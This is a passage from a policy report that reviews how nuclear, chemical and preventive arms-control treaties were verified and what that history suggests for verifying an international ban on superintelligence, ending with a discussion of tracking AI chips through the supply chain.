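The first two agreements, signed in May 1972, relied entirely on national technical means. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. SALT I, an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Most land-based launchers were silos, large concrete shafts that are hard to dig unnoticed. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections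 for fear of espionage, according to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The two sides instead promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them, and set up a commission to discuss complaints.

Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union fitted missiles with several warheads that could strike separate targets, so their arsenals could grow while the number of launchers stayed the same. Mobile missiles also made verification difficult. The U.S. Department of Defense notes in its history of the INF Treaty that crews could hide the Soviet SS-20 and move it quickly.

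The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, added on-site inspections. Each side first gave the other a list of its intermediate-range missiles, with their locations and dimensions. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty came into force, inspectors visited the listed sites and made their own inventory. They then watched the missiles being destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* reports that this mostly meant blowing them up unarmed and burning their stages, or cutting them in half. The summary *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the total at 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

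Each side had to announce when and where it would destroy missiles, and to update its list every six months. The other side could check the list by making 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. American teams carried out or escorted more than 600 inspections of all types between 1988 and 1991, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

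The INF Treaty also let each side continuously monitor one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20, went on making the SS-25, a legal missile with a very similar first stage. About 30 American monitors lived beside the plant but never went inside. Fences and sensors covered the perimeter, and anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, with advance notice. The monitors measured it there and could X-ray it if they were still in doubt. Soviet monitors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah.

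START I, signed in 1991, applied these methods to long-range weapons. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The inspection protocol alone ran to 74 pages (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Different types of missile had to be distinguishable from outside, and the parties sometimes had to display weapons for inspectors or satellites. They also had to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, which helped the other side work out how many warheads a new type could carry.

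New START, signed in 2010, simplified the system. Under it, the United States and Russia tracked each other's missiles from the factory until they went out of service. Each country had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other's satellites could look for it. Each missile carried a unique identifier, and a shared database recorded its location. If a missile moved to another base or went out of service, its owner had to notify the other country, whose inspectors could later check whether the missile with that identifier was where the database placed it. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reported in 2012 that the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications since the treaty took effect in February 2011.

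| Agreement | Limit for each side | On-site inspections allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | None |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 20 at short notice, later 15, then 10 |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Up to 28 |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads | 18 |

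Eighteen inspections a year are enough to check hundreds of missiles because the host does not know which ones the inspectors will choose. Ten of the 18 were for bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country declares 400 missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on 40 of them, which would exceed the 1,550-warhead limit by less than 3%. If inspectors open one missile at random on each of the ten visits to these bases, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation within a year and a 96% chance within three years.

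This works only for weapons on the list. Under all three inspection treaties, inspectors went to declared sites, and each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones. Permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory had partly covered that gap, because a missile could not reach a secret base without inspectors seeing it leave the factory. New START did not include this monitoring. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the Bush administration agreed to end it and that Russia later refused to restore it. According to Baker, it had reportedly been expensive and not very useful. The Union of Concerned Scientists expected the remaining measures to reveal any militarily significant breach.

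### Why the treaties counted missiles

Nuclear arms treaties have mostly counted the vehicles that carry warheads, not the warheads themselves. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START talks, gives two practical reasons in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Satellites can easily see missiles and launchers, and inspectors can count them as they are destroyed. Warheads are small, and neither country was willing to let foreigners into the buildings where it kept and dismantled them.

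Counting vehicles also suited the purpose of the treaties. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the negotiators mainly wanted to rule out a surprise attack that would disarm the other side, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in such an attack. Even the INF Treaty let both countries keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed and adapt them for other weapons.

START I estimated the number of warheads with a counting rule. Each missile was counted as carrying the most warheads its owner had ever tested on that type, so every SS-18 counted as ten warheads. New START replaced this rule with inspections, in which the host opened the front of a missile and inspectors counted the objects on it, which were covered to hide their design.

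Models, like warheads, are too easy to hide, so a superintelligence ban that limits chips would count the hardware needed to run them, much as arms treaties count missiles and bombers. A stored warhead is harmless until somebody mounts it on a missile or bomber, which inspectors may notice. However, someone who had secretly trained a prohibited model could run it on chips that the ban leaves in ordinary use. Counting chips can therefore make such a model harder to produce, but it gives much less protection once the model exists.

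### Destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, set a harder task than a ceiling on missiles because its members had to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked and sealed the declared stocks, then monitored the destruction on site whenever the plants were operating. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both long after the original deadline. By then the members had destroyed every declared stockpile, a total of about 72,000 tonnes.

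Inspectors could be confident about those tonnes because they had watched them being destroyed, but this did not establish whether the declarations covered everything. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between verifying that a declaration is correct (what it lists is there) and verifying that it is complete (the state has nothing else).

Syria's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention was incomplete. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. In 2017, however, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors also found traces of undeclared chemicals, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. After the government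 fell, the United States was still urging its successors to deal with the remaining chemical weapons sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

Part of the evidence against Syria came from victims. Using a forbidden weapon exposes it, so a state that hides nerve gas can be caught before it has used all of it. If a superintelligence's builders could not control it, detecting it at first use might be too late.

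Any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site that another member has not declared. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. This right is much stronger than the one in the 2025 draft for a superintelligence ban, which would let the United States or China block an inspection alone. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria.

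Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and may have exposed an intelligence source, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they involve no accusation. In 2011, the first year of New START, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their routine inspections. The 20 challenge inspections a year that the superintelligence draft allows might therefore matter less than a smaller number of routine, random visits by each side.

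### Hearing a nuclear test from far away

A ban on nuclear testing forbids an event, and large explosions are easy to detect. The first such treaty, in 1963, covered only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear tests. It is still not in force, but most of its monitoring network already works. The plan is for 337 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Analysts locate a test from its vibrations much as they locate an earthquake.

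The network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. This is unusually good evidence, since the announcements provide a list to check the network against. A system with only a 60% chance of detecting each test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding all six. But North Korea was not trying to hide its tests, and smaller explosions are harder to detect.

When the American Senate debated the treaty, Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation argued in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) that an elaborate monitoring system that misses small tests is worse than none, because governments will take a lack of detections as proof that nobody is cheating. He pointed out that American intelligence could not tell whether Russia had conducted a secret test that September. His argument depends on governments drawing that conclusion. They could instead treat a lack of detections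 as strong evidence against large tests and weak evidence against tiny ones, although a government that wants to believe in a treaty may not be so careful.

Training a large model also has physical effects, such as heat and heavy electricity use, but data centres doing other work have them too. No signal that can be detected from another country distinguishes a banned training run from permitted computing.

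### How much the good record proves

Baker examined how often verification had failed under the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear treaty. The three systems were the newer, more intrusive inspections to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Russian inspections under the INF Treaty and the two START treaties, and the test-ban monitoring network. He found no known major failure in any of them. Weaker earlier systems had failed, most seriously in Iraq, where inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme.

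Baker's result is encouraging, but it rests on few cases. He calls the newer inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. For the American-Russian inspection treaties, he found only one allegation of a serious secret violation, the Russian cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty. The United States detected it, but a system that caught only half of all violations would have had an even chance of detecting it too.

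Even that success was slow. By Baker's account, the United States accused Russia about five years after Russia began developing the missile. He tentatively judges this adequate, since Russia had not finished testing the missile and, five years after the accusation, had reportedly deployed fewer than 100. Inspections had ended long before, so the United States detected the violation mostly through national technical means. Gottemoeller raised the missile with Russian officials more than 20 times between 2013 and 2016, but they never acknowledged that it existed. Detection came early enough to prevent a large military advantage, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Five years might be far too long if the violation were a secret effort to build superintelligence.

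Violations that nobody discovered are missing from the record, which makes any verification system look better than it is. Baker accepts this but gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain secret. A state that wants to deter its enemies or gain prestige has to let others know about its bomb, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Verification failures can also be discovered later, as they were in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

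The first of these reasons is weaker for superintelligence. A government close to building it would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would encourage its rivals to stop the project. New leaders might still reveal an abandoned project, but perhaps only years later.

The treaties also left both sides with less reason to cheat than a superintelligence ban might. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either country to change its planned nuclear forces much. A limit close to what a country wanted anyway is easy to keep, and no determined violator tests its verification. A superintelligence ban would require the leading AI companies to give up what they are trying to build.

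Missiles were also easier to inspect than AI chips would be. The INF Treaty eliminated fewer than 3,000 missiles, most of them longer than a car, and only a few factories had made them. AI chips fit in a hand, factories make them by the million, and private companies own most of them. The lifecycle method of identifiers, notifications and random visits could in principle work for chips, but the experience with missiles does not show that it would work at that scale.

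### When relations break down

Some sceptics think that verification works only when the two sides get on well enough to have little need for it. The history gives this view considerable support. The Soviet Union refused inspections in 1972 and accepted intrusive ones only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. In 2002, when relations were good, the United States and Russia signed a treaty that limited each to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify the treaty after START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because large arsenals are expensive.

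Verification can survive a serious quarrel. Inspections under New START continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States and Russia suspended them by agreement in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow, attributes this mainly to the duty to report where Russian bombers were. Ukraine was attacking the bombers' airfields at the time, apparently with the help of American intelligence, so reports that had reassured the United States in peacetime could now help it choose targets.

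The United States then withheld its own data and refused Russian inspections, which left both countries with roughly the methods of 1972. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that even with these methods, the State Department had high confidence in January 2025 that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. A critic of the treaty told The Washington Times (2026) that nobody could count the warheads on a missile's nose "unless you're Superman", and believed that Russia had greatly enlarged its stockpile. The State Department's finding covers only deployed warheads, so it does not rule that out.

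Under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, some uncertainty about the count may be tolerable. A superintelligence ban would have no such margin, so it would depend more on cooperative measures than New START did, and those measures were the first to end when relations between the United States and Russia broke down.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its numerical limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump had said this sounded like a good idea, but according to FAS's *The Aftermath* he apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era* reports that Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, had advised against an extension without inspections and data exchange. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over*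 (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

No new treaty has followed. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in a declaration published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that there were still no negotiations on a successor in December.

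The end of New START also removed its promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. American-Russian verification had relied on such a promise since 1972. FAS adds that budget cuts have left the responsible American agencies less able to carry out a new agreement. A superintelligence ban would need China's cooperation more than that of any other country except the United States, but China has no comparable experience with verification. It has never accepted a negotiated limit on its nuclear arsenal, and in 2024 it turned down a second round of arms-control talks with Washington. American and Chinese inspectors would have to build from scratch the routines that American and Soviet inspectors developed over decades.

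## How bans made in advance have fared

The treaties on missiles and chemical weapons covered weapons that states already had. States have also agreed several times to prohibit a weapon before anyone had used or deployed it, which is closer to what a ban on superintelligence would do. The table lists four such bans. As far as anyone knows, no state has violated any of them, although none allows inspections of factories or laboratories.

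| Ban | What it prohibits | What existed at the time | Checks in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or elsewhere in space | Bombs, rockets and satellites, but no bomb stationed in orbit | Visits to installations on the moon, requests to observe launches |
| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Placing the same weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast | Proposals | Observation from outside, complaint to the UN Security Council |
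| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Hostile use of techniques that alter nature with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Cloud seeding | A committee of experts, complaint to the Security Council |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Prototypes, and at least one model for sale | None |

### Bombs in orbit

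By 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union could probably have put a nuclear weapon into orbit. They had carried out about 18 high-altitude nuclear tests between 1958 and 1962, according to *FAQ*, a Secure World Foundation briefing by Samson, Walton and Brett. One American test, Starfish Prime, darkened streetlights 1,400 km away in Hawaii and eventually disabled at least six satellites. But an orbiting bomb was a worse way to attack a city than a missile on the ground. It passes over any given target only at certain times, the other side can track it, and it is hard to repair.

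The Soviet Union came close to breaking the Outer Space Treaty. From the late 1960s it deployed a missile designed to send its warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The United States decided that testing this missile without a nuclear warhead did not break the treaty.

The treaty faced a more serious challenge in February 2024, when the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite system that would violate it. Officials later confirmed that they meant a nuclear weapon (The Space Review, *Russian research on space nukes and alternative counterspace weapons (part 1)*). American suspicion centres on Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 to an unusual altitude of about 2,100 km. Russia says the satellite tests electronics under radiation, but an American official replied that the radiation at that altitude is too weak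 for the accelerated tests Russia describes. The German research institute SWP (2025) reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon, although American media have claimed that it carries a dummy warhead. The satellite may no longer work, since radar and telescope data showed it spinning erratically (Taipei Times, 2025).

Other countries can measure the satellite's orbit and see that it is tumbling, but they can't see what is inside, and the treaty gives them no right to inspect a payload before launch. The treaty prohibits only placing nuclear weapons in space, so Russia could develop one on the ground without breaking it. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution calling on states not to develop such weapons either. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The General Assembly passed a similar but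 non-binding resolution that December by 167 votes to 4.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit worked for decades with hardly any verification, but that may have been because few people wanted such weapons. Their military value has risen since then because armed forces now depend on thousands of satellites in low orbit, which one nuclear explosion could cripple. FPRI's *Russian Thinking About Anti-Satellite Warfare* (2026) argues that American plans for missile interceptors in space give Russian planners a growing incentive to use nuclear weapons against satellites.

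### Seabeds, weather and lasers

The Seabed Treaty required even less of its members. A missile fixed to the ocean floor is hard to maintain and cannot be moved easily once an enemy finds it. The treaty did not restrict submarines, which can move. A member that suspects another of a violation can observe the site without interfering, ask for consultations and eventually complain to the Security Council.

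The Environmental Modification Convention followed an attempt to use the weather in war. From 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. The seeding stopped five years before the convention, and its effect on the war was doubtful. Negotiators also had in mind far more powerful techniques, such as setting off earthquakes or steering hurricanes, which nobody had then or has developed since. The convention permits peaceful research on all of these techniques. No state has used its complaint procedure.

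Blinding lasers are a better precedent, because they were nearly ready. In 1995 the International Committee of the Red Cross thought that their production and spread were imminent, and a Chinese company was already advertising one. The protocol banning them still lets armed forces use lasers for most of what they wanted, including finding ranges, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy. It allows dazzling even though a laser that dazzles someone a mile away may blind a person standing closer. The ban covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind, and it prohibits their use and transfer but not their development.

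### Why these bans held

Scharre and Lamberth judge arms control by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of making a crisis worse. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply, whether they can tell if others are complying, and how many must agree. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, and many of the successes they find involve weapons that were not very effective.

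The four bans fit this pattern. The ban on weather weapons held because the weapons were difficult to develop, and the other bans held mostly because the weapons had little military value. Verification contributed very little, although it helped that only a few states could reach orbit or the deep sea and that they could watch each other there.

Poison gas is a partial exception, since it has some military value. It forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Yet most states have not used it, partly because they expected their enemies to use it in return. In the Second World War, Germany never used gas against a power that could retaliate. This restraint works only if the victim can respond after the first violation. A state that learned of a rival's superintelligence might have nothing comparable to respond with.

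The four successes are weak evidence that a ban would hold for a technology that states badly want. As with the Cold War limits on missiles, few governments had much reason to cheat, so their compliance is a poor guide to how a tempted government would behave. Some governments may also have cheated without being caught. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of it.

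This scepticism can go too far, because the record probably understates how often states can restrain themselves. When nobody has built a weapon, it is easy to conclude afterwards that nobody wanted it, and historians rarely write about projects that governments dropped early. Officials who banned blinding lasers did not know that their armies would manage well without them. Still, the record contains no unverified ban that stopped rivals from building something each thought decisive.

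A ban on superintelligence does badly on desirability because governments and companies expect enormous economic and military gains from more capable AI, while the horror that might outweigh those gains is disputed and nobody has seen it. The ban looks somewhat better on feasibility, because two countries could make it work for a time and no army would have to give up a weapon it already depends on.

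Scharre and Lamberth also think that bans on new technologies do better when they target a weapon's intended purpose, because technical details go out of date. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released the gas from canisters instead. The numerical limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could also go out of date.

### The plan to own the atom

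In 1946 American officials faced a technology that rivals did want. The Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how to control atomic energy, and the committee asked five consultants to study the facts. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. After about seven weeks, the consultants unanimously rejected any ban on atomic weapons that relied on inspection alone, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

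Their main reason was that peaceful and military programmes use the same mines and plants for most steps of production. A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If states may own such reactors and merely promise not to misuse them, an inspector has to work out what the owner intends.

The consultants also thought inspection was impractical. They cite an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant against theft by its own government would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank as well as read the instruments. Inspectors would also need to know where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that talented people would want a career looking for other people's bad faith. An agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind, and its staff could hardly search for types of factory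 they didn't know about.

The presence of even good inspectors would constantly call the host's honesty into question, and a government might start a secret programme as insurance if it distrusted its rival. The consultants believed this rivalry would ruin any system of policing, however ingenious.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed taking dangerous nuclear activities away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making medical tracers or running small research reactors.

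This would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is illegal, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues wanted such signals to come early enough for other states to act. They accepted that the Authority could not defend its plants against a host country, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized those on its own territory would then gain no lead, because its rivals could seize theirs.

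The draft treaty on superintelligence applies the same principle to undeclared chip clusters, but it would leave data centres with their present owners, under inspection. The consultants considered that arrangement hopeless for atomic energy. An international body that owned all the large data centres would be closer to their plan, but it would take over an industry that already serves more than a billion people, whereas no atomic power industry existed in 1946.

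The 1946 plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same. AI chips are a similar bottleneck today. If better algorithms made dangerous training possible on ordinary computers, a ban on superintelligence would be much harder to verify.

The consultants expected the Authority to "denature" its nuclear fuel so that states could run power reactors on it but could not readily make bombs from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is not technically possible. The line between safe and dangerous activities was therefore less secure than the consultants believed, though they had warned that it would need constant review.

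### How the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

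Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and measures to check compliance would come later. The veto would stay.

The order of steps in each side's plan would have left the other side vulnerable. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources early, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end and could still withdraw. Under the Soviet plan, the only country with atomic bombs would have given them up before anyone could check whether another was building them. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed the locations of Soviet facilities, which it could then have bombed.

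On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union rejected a second majority report in 1947, and in 1948 the majority decided there was no point in going on, according to Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*.

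Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but the proposal may have been meant only to improve the Soviet Union's image. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials were half-hearted too, because they expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for years. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

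Nobody put the plan into practice, so nobody can tell from its failure whether international ownership would have made a ban verifiable. The failure does show that two governments can accept that a technology is terrible and still both prefer to have it. A ban on superintelligence could run into the same dispute over whether the country in the lead, here the one with the leading AI companies, should stop before its rivals open their facilities to inspectors.

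### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 took roughly the approach that the consultants had rejected. Its members may run their own reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The treaty is preventive only for members other than the five recognised nuclear powers, and unlike a ban on superintelligence, it covers a weapon already shown to work.

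The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is much better than one would have expected from the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine states have them, and about 190 have joined the treaty.

The failures fall into several groups:

- India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.
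- North Korea joined in 1985, broke the rules, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.
- Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes as members, and Syria secretly built a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.
- Iran hid enrichment work for years, though it has always denied wanting a bomb. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board declared it in breach of its obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

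Most of the treaty's nearly 190 members never wanted a bomb, so it is fairer to compare this short list with the states that at least considered a weapons programme. Between 31 and 38 states have done so, including the five recognised powers. Ten of them, or between a quarter and a third, eventually built weapons: today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. The majority stopped before building any.

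Inspection is only part of the reason that few countries have acquired nuclear weapons. Allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop, and exporters restricted sales of sensitive equipment. Several violations also came to light by other means. Iraq's programme was exposed after the country lost a war, an Iranian opposition group publicised the enrichment site at Natanz, and Libya gave up its programme soon after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts.

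The treaty is nevertheless the best evidence that a preventive ban can restrain states that want what it prohibits. It relied on inspections, rewards and punishments, and on the difficulty of making the material for a bomb. The world has also survived the treaty's failures. North Korea's bomb made East Asia more dangerous, but it did not end the treaty or let North Korea disarm every other country.

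### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which, like superintelligence, do not exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

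In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from reversed molecules, could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria, which could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The group, which included researchers who had been working towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real.

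Some scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. In 2025 an ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In 2026 restraint still depended mainly on researchers and funders, with no treaty specifically on mirror bacteria and no inspectors.

By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, a ban on making living mirror cells has better prospects than one on superintelligence. An uncontrollable germ would threaten the country that made it, so its military value is low. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Few laboratories have the skills to make such a cell, and no large industry depends on making one. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each more capable model they build on the way to superintelligence.

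Both cases raise the problem of where to stop research. A rule against creating a mirror bacterium is clear, but it takes effect only at the last step, so scientists also have to decide whether to restrict earlier steps. One such step is building a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. A mirror ribosome is not dangerous by itself and could help produce drugs, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to making the whole organism.

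## Following chips from the factory to the data centre

A ban that limits computing power can work only if inspectors know where the AI chips are. They could search for data centres or follow chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect following the chips to be more reliable. Very few companies can make AI chips, whereas a developer may be able to spread one training run over many small data centres that are each easy to overlook. Inspectors would count the existing chips once and then record every new one. The record would not include chips that companies bought earlier and never reported.

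### From the lithography machine to the loading dock

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 cm across. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced processors.

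An AI processor also needs very fast memory right beside it, or it would spend most of its time waiting for data. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. In a step called advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and several of these stacks into one finished chip. TSMC dominates this step too. Companies such as Supermicro and Dell then build the chips into servers, often eight to a machine.

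| Stage | Main suppliers | What an inspector could count | How chips could leave the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | EUV machines sold and installed | A machine goes to an undeclared plant |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers, working processors and rejects | The plant reports working processors as rejects, or sells them to a front company |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made and delivered | A buyer builds up a secret stock |
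| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, each with its own identity | The plant packages an extra batch without recording it |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Asus and others | Servers and the chips inside them | A front company buys the servers |
| Shipment | Distributors, resellers, freight companies | Sealed crates, and serial numbers on arrival | Someone diverts the crate or swaps its contents |

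Chipmaking machines are much easier to track than the chips they make. An EUV machine costs about $350 million and travels in 13 truck-sized containers, according to The Republic of Agora (2024), and its owner needs extensive help from ASML to keep it running. An H100 chip costs roughly $40,000, and 609 of them fit in a small freight box.

At the wafer plant, the number of rejects is the hardest thing to verify. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the one in an H100, and some are always faulty. If a group of plants made 10 million AI processors a year and 20% failed, reporting a 21% failure rate would leave 100,000 working processors off the record. Inspectors would therefore have to test rejects and watch the plant destroy them.

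The memory makers' records offer a cross-check. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so those 100,000 hidden processors would need 500,000 stacks. Anyone hiding the processors would have to falsify the records of at least two companies, probably in different countries.

The packaging plant is the natural place for a guarded exit like the one at the Votkinsk missile factory, because that is where a processor becomes a usable AI chip. Inspectors could register each chip's identity as it left. Once chips leave the plant, the number of companies handling them grows quickly. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that a chip may pass from a server maker to a distributor and then a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can exploit each of these sales.

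Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking could work for new chips with today's technology. Inspectors would follow every chip from the factory into a monitored data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop production. They think nobody can currently build a secret plant for frontier AI chips because such plants are too large and complex. If tracking failed, states could halt all production, since only a handful of plants matter.

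Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave politics out of this assessment. TSMC is based in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and whose government it does not recognise. A ban run by the United States and China would have to put inspectors whom China trusts into Taiwanese factories, with Taiwan's consent.

### China's own supply chain

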